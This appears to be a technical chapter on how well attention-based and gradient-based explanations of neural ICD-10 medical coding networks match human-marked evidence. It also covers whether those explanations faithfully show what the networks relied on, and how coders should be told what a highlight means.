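An auditor can change an input and rerun the network, but most people who receive an explanation see only the highlighted text and have to make a decision. Researchers have studied this situation most closely in medical coding. After a hospital stay, a trained coder reads the patient's records and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. The American versions of its tenth edition, ICD-10, contain more than 140,000 codes, and a stay typically needs about 16. A network can suggest codes, but someone still has to check them, since 71% of the eight codes CAML ranked highest for each note were correct.

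To check a suggested code, the coder has to find the evidence for it in a note of a thousand words or more. Each code needs its own evidence, because a passage that justifies a code for endocarditis doesn't justify one for high blood pressure. Unlike for a lactate forecast, people have marked the evidence for individual codes in several hundred notes, so researchers can compare each column of weights with the passages people marked.

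### A physician's ratings in 2018

Before such marked notes existed, Mullenbach and colleagues asked one physician to rate CAML's explanations. They drew 100 predicted codes at random from the test data. For each code, they took the four-word passage with the largest attention weight and added five words on either side. They did the same with three other methods:

- a logistic regression on single words, which scored a passage by adding up its words' coefficients for the code
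- a convolutional network with max-pooling instead of attention
- a search for the passage most similar to the code's official description

The physician saw the code, its description and the four passages, but not the names of the methods, and selected every passage that adequately explained the code. The physician gave some of these the higher rating of "highly informative".

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
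|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling network | 36 | 13 |

CAML and the description search did about equally well, since differences of two in 100 could easily be due to chance. But the description search uses no prediction network. It compares words in the note with words in the code's title, so its passages contain no information about how CAML reached a prediction. The physician's ratings therefore measure plausibility, meaning whether a passage is good evidence for a code, and not whether CAML depended on it.

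The comparison somewhat favoured the description search, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases in which no passage shared a word with the description, as happens for about 12% of the codes in the test notes. Attention has an advantage in those cases, since it can find evidence worded differently from the description. But it can also miss evidence that shares words with the description. For a code meaning unspecified systolic heart failure, CAML chose a passage about a leaking mitral valve, while the logistic regression chose one containing "systolic dysfunction", which the physician rated highly informative.

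In a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues, annotators used a similar scale, rating each explanation as highly informative, informative or irrelevant, according to *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025). Kim and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate a coding network and used its coefficients as explanations. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports that these coefficients were no better than attention weights.

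### Notes with marked evidence

Ratings have to be collected again for every new method, but notes with the evidence marked can be reused. MDACE, the first collection of such notes, appeared in 2023 and covers 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III. One team of professional coders marked enough evidence to justify each code, and a second team marked all the evidence in a smaller set of records.

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, compared the two teams on the 118 notes that both had coded. The teams agreed on 331 codes, while another 1,602 appeared in only one team's work, partly because the teams followed different coding rules. Beckh and colleagues expected the shorter evidence to be a subset of the complete evidence, but it was a strict subset for only 55 of the 331 shared codes. A network's evidence that doesn't match one team's might therefore match the other's.

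Codes also differ in how hard their evidence is to recognise. For high blood pressure, the coders marked 133 passages that used only eight different wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". For a history of nicotine dependence, they marked 20 passages with 19 different wordings. One of these was "the distant past", which makes sense only with the rest of its sentence.

Li and colleagues object that MDACE usually marks a single passage per code. In one note, the only passage marked as evidence for long-term use of anti-clotting drugs is "plavix 75 mg", although the note also lists aspirin and clopidogrel, the generic name of Plavix. A network that highlights "clopidogrel" would lose points for a correct answer. MDACE's coders also assigned codes from scratch, so on average only 37% of a note's codes match those in the original data, on which most networks train.

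Li and colleagues therefore built a new collection from 150 notes in MIMIC-IV, a more recent set of hospital records. An annotator with a medical degree received each note with its existing ICD-10 codes and marked every word, phrase or sentence that supported a code. This produced 5,391 passages, or about 36 per note, compared with 14 in MDACE. The passages are also longer, averaging 5.4 tokens compared with 2.1 in MDACE.

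The annotators found no evidence for about 200 of the 2,422 codes, often the code for a history of nicotine dependence. Li and colleagues attribute this mostly to errors in the original coding. If a network predicts such a code, a heat map that scales its colours to the largest weight will still highlight part of the input.

### Keeping or removing the attended text

Li and colleagues first tested faithfulness, using two erasure tests on the text itself. Let $P(x)$ be a network's precision on whole notes and $r$ the tokens with the largest attention weights. The two measures are the relative losses in precision when only $r$ remains and when $r$ is removed:

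$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{P(x) - P(r)}{P(x)}, \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{P(x) - P(x \setminus r)}{P(x)}$$

If the weights identify the text that the network needs, the first loss should be small and the second large. The networks were CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, which puts LAAT's attention layer on top of a Transformer pretrained on medical text. These are the results for all codes in MIMIC-IV, where precision is the share of correct codes among the top eight:

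| Network | Whole note | Only the top 200 tokens | Without the top 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1% | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| LAAT | 69.0% | 60.5% | 18.7% |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |

PLM-ICD kept most of its precision with only 13% of the text. When the attended tokens were removed, LAAT lost almost three quarters of its precision and PLM-ICD lost about half. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. Hospital notes repeat information, so deleting one mention of hypertension may leave others.

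CAML did worst on both tests, but the tests may be unfair to it. Its weights apply to ten-word windows, while the tests keep or remove individual tokens. Keeping a token without its neighbours loses most of the window that received the weight, and removing only that token leaves most of the window in place.

The paper's text gives PLM-ICD's loss with 200 tokens as 10% for the 50 most common codes and 25% for all codes. These figures appear to be swapped, because the detailed results show a fall from 69.8% to 63.1% for all codes, which is a loss of about 10%. The 25% loss for the common codes is probably not due to missing text, because precision among the top five codes was 49.7% with 200 tokens and only 52.2% with 90% of the note. Micro-averaged F1 for the common codes fell only slightly, from 73.4% on whole notes to 70.1% with 200 tokens.

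The results are worse for rare codes. When PLM-ICD had to choose among all codes with only 200 tokens, its macro-averaged F1 fell from 19.7% to 6.7%. The high precision in the table comes from the few codes the network is most confident about, which tend to be common. A good sufficiency score therefore does not guarantee that the heat map for a rare diagnosis contains what the network needed.

These tests would be more informative with a control that keeps or removes 200 random tokens. They also pool the codes, so they don't show whether the text highlighted for one code matters more for that code than for others. The specificity score proposed earlier would measure this.

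### Why agreement with people can be low

Li and colleagues then compared the attention weights with the marked evidence in 64 of the notes. They also gave Gemini 2 Flash, a general language model from Google, each note with one code at a time and asked it to copy out the relevant passages. They scored the results with a token-level F1 that ignores the tokens' position in the note. PLM-ICD's attention scored 8.8%, LAAT's 7.2% and CAML's 6.5%, compared with 37.3% for Gemini.

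Most of this gap comes from the number of tokens each method selected. If a method selects $S$ tokens, people marked $H$, and $M$ tokens match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{S + H}$$

Li and colleagues selected PLM-ICD's 200 tokens with the largest weights for every code, however short the evidence was. Across all codes, this gave about 120,800 distinct tokens, against 10,300 marked ones, so PLM-ICD's score could not have exceeded 15.7% even if it had found every marked token. Gemini determined how much text to copy and selected about 18,900 tokens, against 8,200 marked ones, so its score could have reached 60.2%. The two methods found similar shares of the marked tokens, 56.4% for PLM-ICD and 61.9% for Gemini.

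Selecting fewer tokens narrows the gap but does not close it. In a separate comparison on the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's attention scored 12.0% with 50 tokens per code, and Gemini scored 31.4%.

The human annotators did not fully agree either. When a second annotator marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 notes, the token F1 between the two annotators was 53.3%. A model's agreement with annotators also depends on whether it has learned their habits. Gemini's score for high blood pressure rose from 32.2% to 66.4% after it was given examples of marked evidence from five notes. The examples showed that the annotators marked short terms such as "HTN", but did not change Gemini's medical knowledge.

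Agreement with people also tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Gemini's passages do not show what PLM-ICD used. PLM-ICD might predict high blood pressure partly from a list of drugs that the annotators did not mark, and a faithful heat map would then score lower for highlighting that list. Low agreement can mean that the weights misrepresent the network, that the network relies on unexpected text, or that the cut-off selects too many words. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the text and running the network again.

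### Multiplying attention by gradients

Edin and colleagues compared attention with other explanation methods on the same networks. They used PLM-ICD with a standard attention layer that has one query per code, trained it from ten random starting points, and tested the explanations on 61 MDACE notes. They counted a word as evidence if its score exceeded a threshold chosen on 60 other notes.

They noticed that attention and gradients often failed on different words, so they multiplied the two. For code $j$ and token $n$, their method, AttInGrad, computes

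$$s_{jn} = A_{jn}\,\left\lVert X_n \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial X_n} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $A_{jn}$ is the attention weight, $X_n$ is the token's embedding before the encoder, and $f_j$ is the output for the code. The second factor alone is the input-times-gradient method. Its gradient passes through the whole network, unlike the gradients with respect to attention weights in earlier sections.

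An invented example for an endocarditis code shows the intended effect:

| Token | Attention weight | Input times gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "endocarditis" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| An opening bracket | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| "septic" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |

Attention ranks the bracket first, the gradient ranks "septic" first, and the product ranks "endocarditis" first. These are the average results on the 61 notes for networks with ordinary training. The last column gives the share of codes for which no token passed the threshold.

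| Method | F1 with marked evidence | Standard deviation across ten networks | No evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Input times gradient | 31.6% | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9% | 3.2 | 5.2% |
| AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.2 | 3.0% |

Attention matched the human annotations better than either gradient method did. Its F1 was about four times as high as in Li and colleagues' study, although the architecture is nearly the same. The two studies used different notes and annotations, but much of the gap probably comes from using a tuned threshold instead of a fixed 200 tokens.

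The high standard deviation for attention matters to anyone who installs an updated version of a network. Edin and colleagues traced much of it to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation marks, which make up 32.2% of the tokens in the notes but only 5.8% in the marked evidence. Networks with more of these tokens among their five highest-weighted had much less plausible explanations, with correlations between −0.7 and −0.9 for the two methods that use attention. In removal tests, these explanations were also less faithful.

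Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about nearby words at these positions. The training loss doesn't determine where the information goes, so the location can change between training runs. When they set the scores of all such tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5% to 40.2% and AttInGrad's from 41.5% to 42.4%, closing more than half of the gap between the methods. The filter makes the heat map look better, but if the network did use information stored at a bracket, removing the bracket from the display doesn't show which word the information came from.

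AttInGrad has a related weakness because it works best when a word's information stays at its own position. If the encoder copies everything about "endocarditis" to the bracket, the bracket has the attention weight but a small gradient, while "endocarditis" has the gradient but little attention. The product of attention and gradient is then small for both. Like attention weights, AttInGrad scores have no sign, so "endocarditis ruled out" could receive a high score.

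AttInGrad was more faithful than attention in removal tests. Removing its top tokens reduced the network's confidence more than removing the gradient methods' top tokens, but keeping only its top tokens preserved the prediction slightly less well than keeping only theirs.

### What training on evidence gained

Edin and colleagues also trained networks with a loss that pulls the attention weights towards the evidence marked in 181 notes. This raised attention's F1 from 36.6% to 42.2%, almost the same as the 41.5% AttInGrad reached without that training. The same training raised AttInGrad's F1 by only 1.5 points.

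The training hardly changed the F1 of the gradient methods, which rose from 31.6% to 32.0% for input times gradient and from 31.9% to 32.2% for integrated gradients. If the networks had learned to rely on better evidence, all the explanation methods should have improved. Edin and colleagues conclude that the training may mainly correct flaws in attention as an explanation and leave the network's underlying logic unchanged. The trained weights were also less faithful than Edin and colleagues' own best combination by one measure. When the networks were given only the highlighted text, their confidence fell twice as much with the trained weights.

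That combination pairs AttInGrad with a training method that needs no marked evidence. They tried three such methods, all meant to stop the network from relying on irrelevant words. One adds the size of the gradient to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{code}} + \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_X L_{\text{code}} \rVert_2$$

Another method trains the network on embeddings with noise chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The third, token masking, hides about 90% of the input features and trains the network to make the same predictions from the rest. With token masking, AttInGrad reached 41.9%, only 0.4 points more than with ordinary training, and the other two methods lowered its score. The improvement over plain attention comes almost entirely from the multiplication. Beckh and colleagues point out that the approach still needs some annotations, because the threshold depends on marked notes.

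Li and colleagues had far more training data because Gemini marked the evidence in more than 83,000 notes. Training PLM-ICD's attention on these marks raised its agreement with people from 12.2% to 13.2% at 50 tokens per code, while its coding accuracy stayed about the same.

They had more success with a different kind of network, which labels each token with the code it supports, or with no code. A note receives a code if any of its tokens has that label. After training on 5,000 notes, token F1 was 27.0%, compared with 12.0% for PLM-ICD's attention. Micro-averaged F1 for the codes barely changed, from 68.2% to 67.8%, but macro-averaged F1 fell from 61.1% to 53.5%. Every code this network predicts comes with highlighted text, because the token labels determine the codes. But the network reads each token in context, so the highlighting doesn't show which surrounding words led to the label.

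### How close the highlights come

A coder may not need an explanation to match the marked evidence exactly, since a highlight in the right sentence is often enough. Beckh and colleagues therefore took two of Edin and colleagues' networks, one trained on marked evidence and one not, and sorted their AttInGrad explanations for 586 pairs of a note and a code into five types. An explanation could be empty, match exactly, match every marked passage with any extra tokens no more than ten tokens away, match partly, or not match at all.

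About 80% of the explanations from the network trained on marked evidence contained at least one correct token. This network also had more exact matches and fewer empty or wrong explanations than the other network, although the two had the same type of match in 74% of cases. Two of the researchers then read the explanations that did not match at all. They judged that 46% of these for one network and 53% for the other had the same meaning as the marked evidence, often because the network had found another mention of the condition. Counting these as well, up to about 90% of the explanations pointed to something relevant.

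These figures are somewhat optimistic. Beckh and colleagues chose the networks whose explanations had scored best, and AttInGrad's quality varies between training runs. More importantly, the test covers the 586 codes that the human coders assigned. The network trained on marked evidence predicted only 374 of them, so the test includes explanations of 212 codes that it would not have suggested. The test also leaves out all the codes that the network suggested wrongly, because nobody had marked evidence for them. A coder would see highlights for those wrong codes too, and that is where a convincing highlight could do harm.

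A designer can fix some of the errors. The tokeniser split "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", written in capitals, into nine pieces, and neither network found it. Highlighting "pirin" inside "aspirin" is confusing, so Beckh and colleagues suggest highlighting whole words. The networks also tended to mark the same condition in several places.

Other highlights are harder to judge. The evidence for high blood pressure sometimes included "ACE", which refers to a class of drugs, and the evidence for depression included "anxiety". A drug that the patient took before admission hints at a disease, but a drug given because of the diagnosis can't justify that diagnosis. But if the network did rely on the drug, the highlight accurately shows that its reason was weak, which a coder would want to know.

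A coder also cannot judge a suggestion by how neat its highlight looks. The networks were more likely to miss a code when their evidence for it was short, and exact matches did not have noticeably higher probabilities than partial ones.

### From ratings to decisions

The ratings and matches above measure whether the highlighted text looks right. Highlights can look right without helping coders make better decisions, and a hospital needs to know whether they help. Edin and colleagues warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may persuade a coder to accept a wrong code, and Beckh and colleagues list both excessive trust and undue rejection as risks. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, manipulated attention weights changed what people believed about a network.

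An invented example shows why average accuracy is not enough to detect this. Suppose a network suggests 100 codes, of which 70 are right:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right codes accepted, of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong codes accepted, of 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 80 | 81 |

The coder makes slightly more correct decisions with highlights but also accepts twice as many wrong codes. The highlights would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy or time saved. For billing, or for a record that later physicians will read, the extra wrong codes may matter more than the gain in correct decisions.

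A user study should include wrong suggestions and report how often coders accept right codes, how often they accept wrong ones, and how long they take. It should randomly assign coders to see no highlights, the network's highlights, or passages found by searching for the code's description. If the description search helps as much as the network's highlights, the benefit comes from finding relevant text quickly, not from insight into the network. Highlights would still be worth providing, but the hospital should present them as a search aid.

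### What to tell someone who sees a heat map

The wording beside a heat map should claim no more than the calculation behind it supports. These sentences are suggestions for a medical coding tool:

| Calculation | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | "The network gave these passages the most weight for this code." | "The network chose this code because of these passages." |
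| AttInGrad | "These words had high attention weights, and the score for this code is sensitive to them." | "These words support this code." |
| Signed contributions in a one-layer network | "This passage raised the score more than ordinary text would." | "The network would reject this code without this passage." |
| Removal of a passage | "Without this passage, the estimated probability falls from 0.90 to 0.35." | "This passage proves the diagnosis." |

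"Start checking here" may be the most useful label for most coders. It doesn't imply anything about why the network suggested a code, and Beckh and colleagues' results support it reasonably well for correct codes. The tool should also warn coders that a highlight does not confirm the code, since wrong suggestions come with highlights too.

A heat map with one colour per code needs a further explanation, because users will compare the colours. A passage may be highlighted more darkly for pneumonia than for diabetes only because the weight for diabetes is spread over more mentions, not because the passage mattered more for pneumonia. If no passage passes the threshold, the tool should display a message to that effect instead of rescaling the colours until a passage is highlighted. Coders should also be told that the highlights may move after an update even if the suggested codes stay the same.

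Text that isn't highlighted can still be relevant. In Edin and colleagues' tests, the five tokens with the highest attention weights included only about 40% of the tokens that people had marked, and the network may have used words that nobody marked. Coders should search the rest of the note before rejecting a code because the highlighted passage is weak, so the tool should keep the whole note on the screen.
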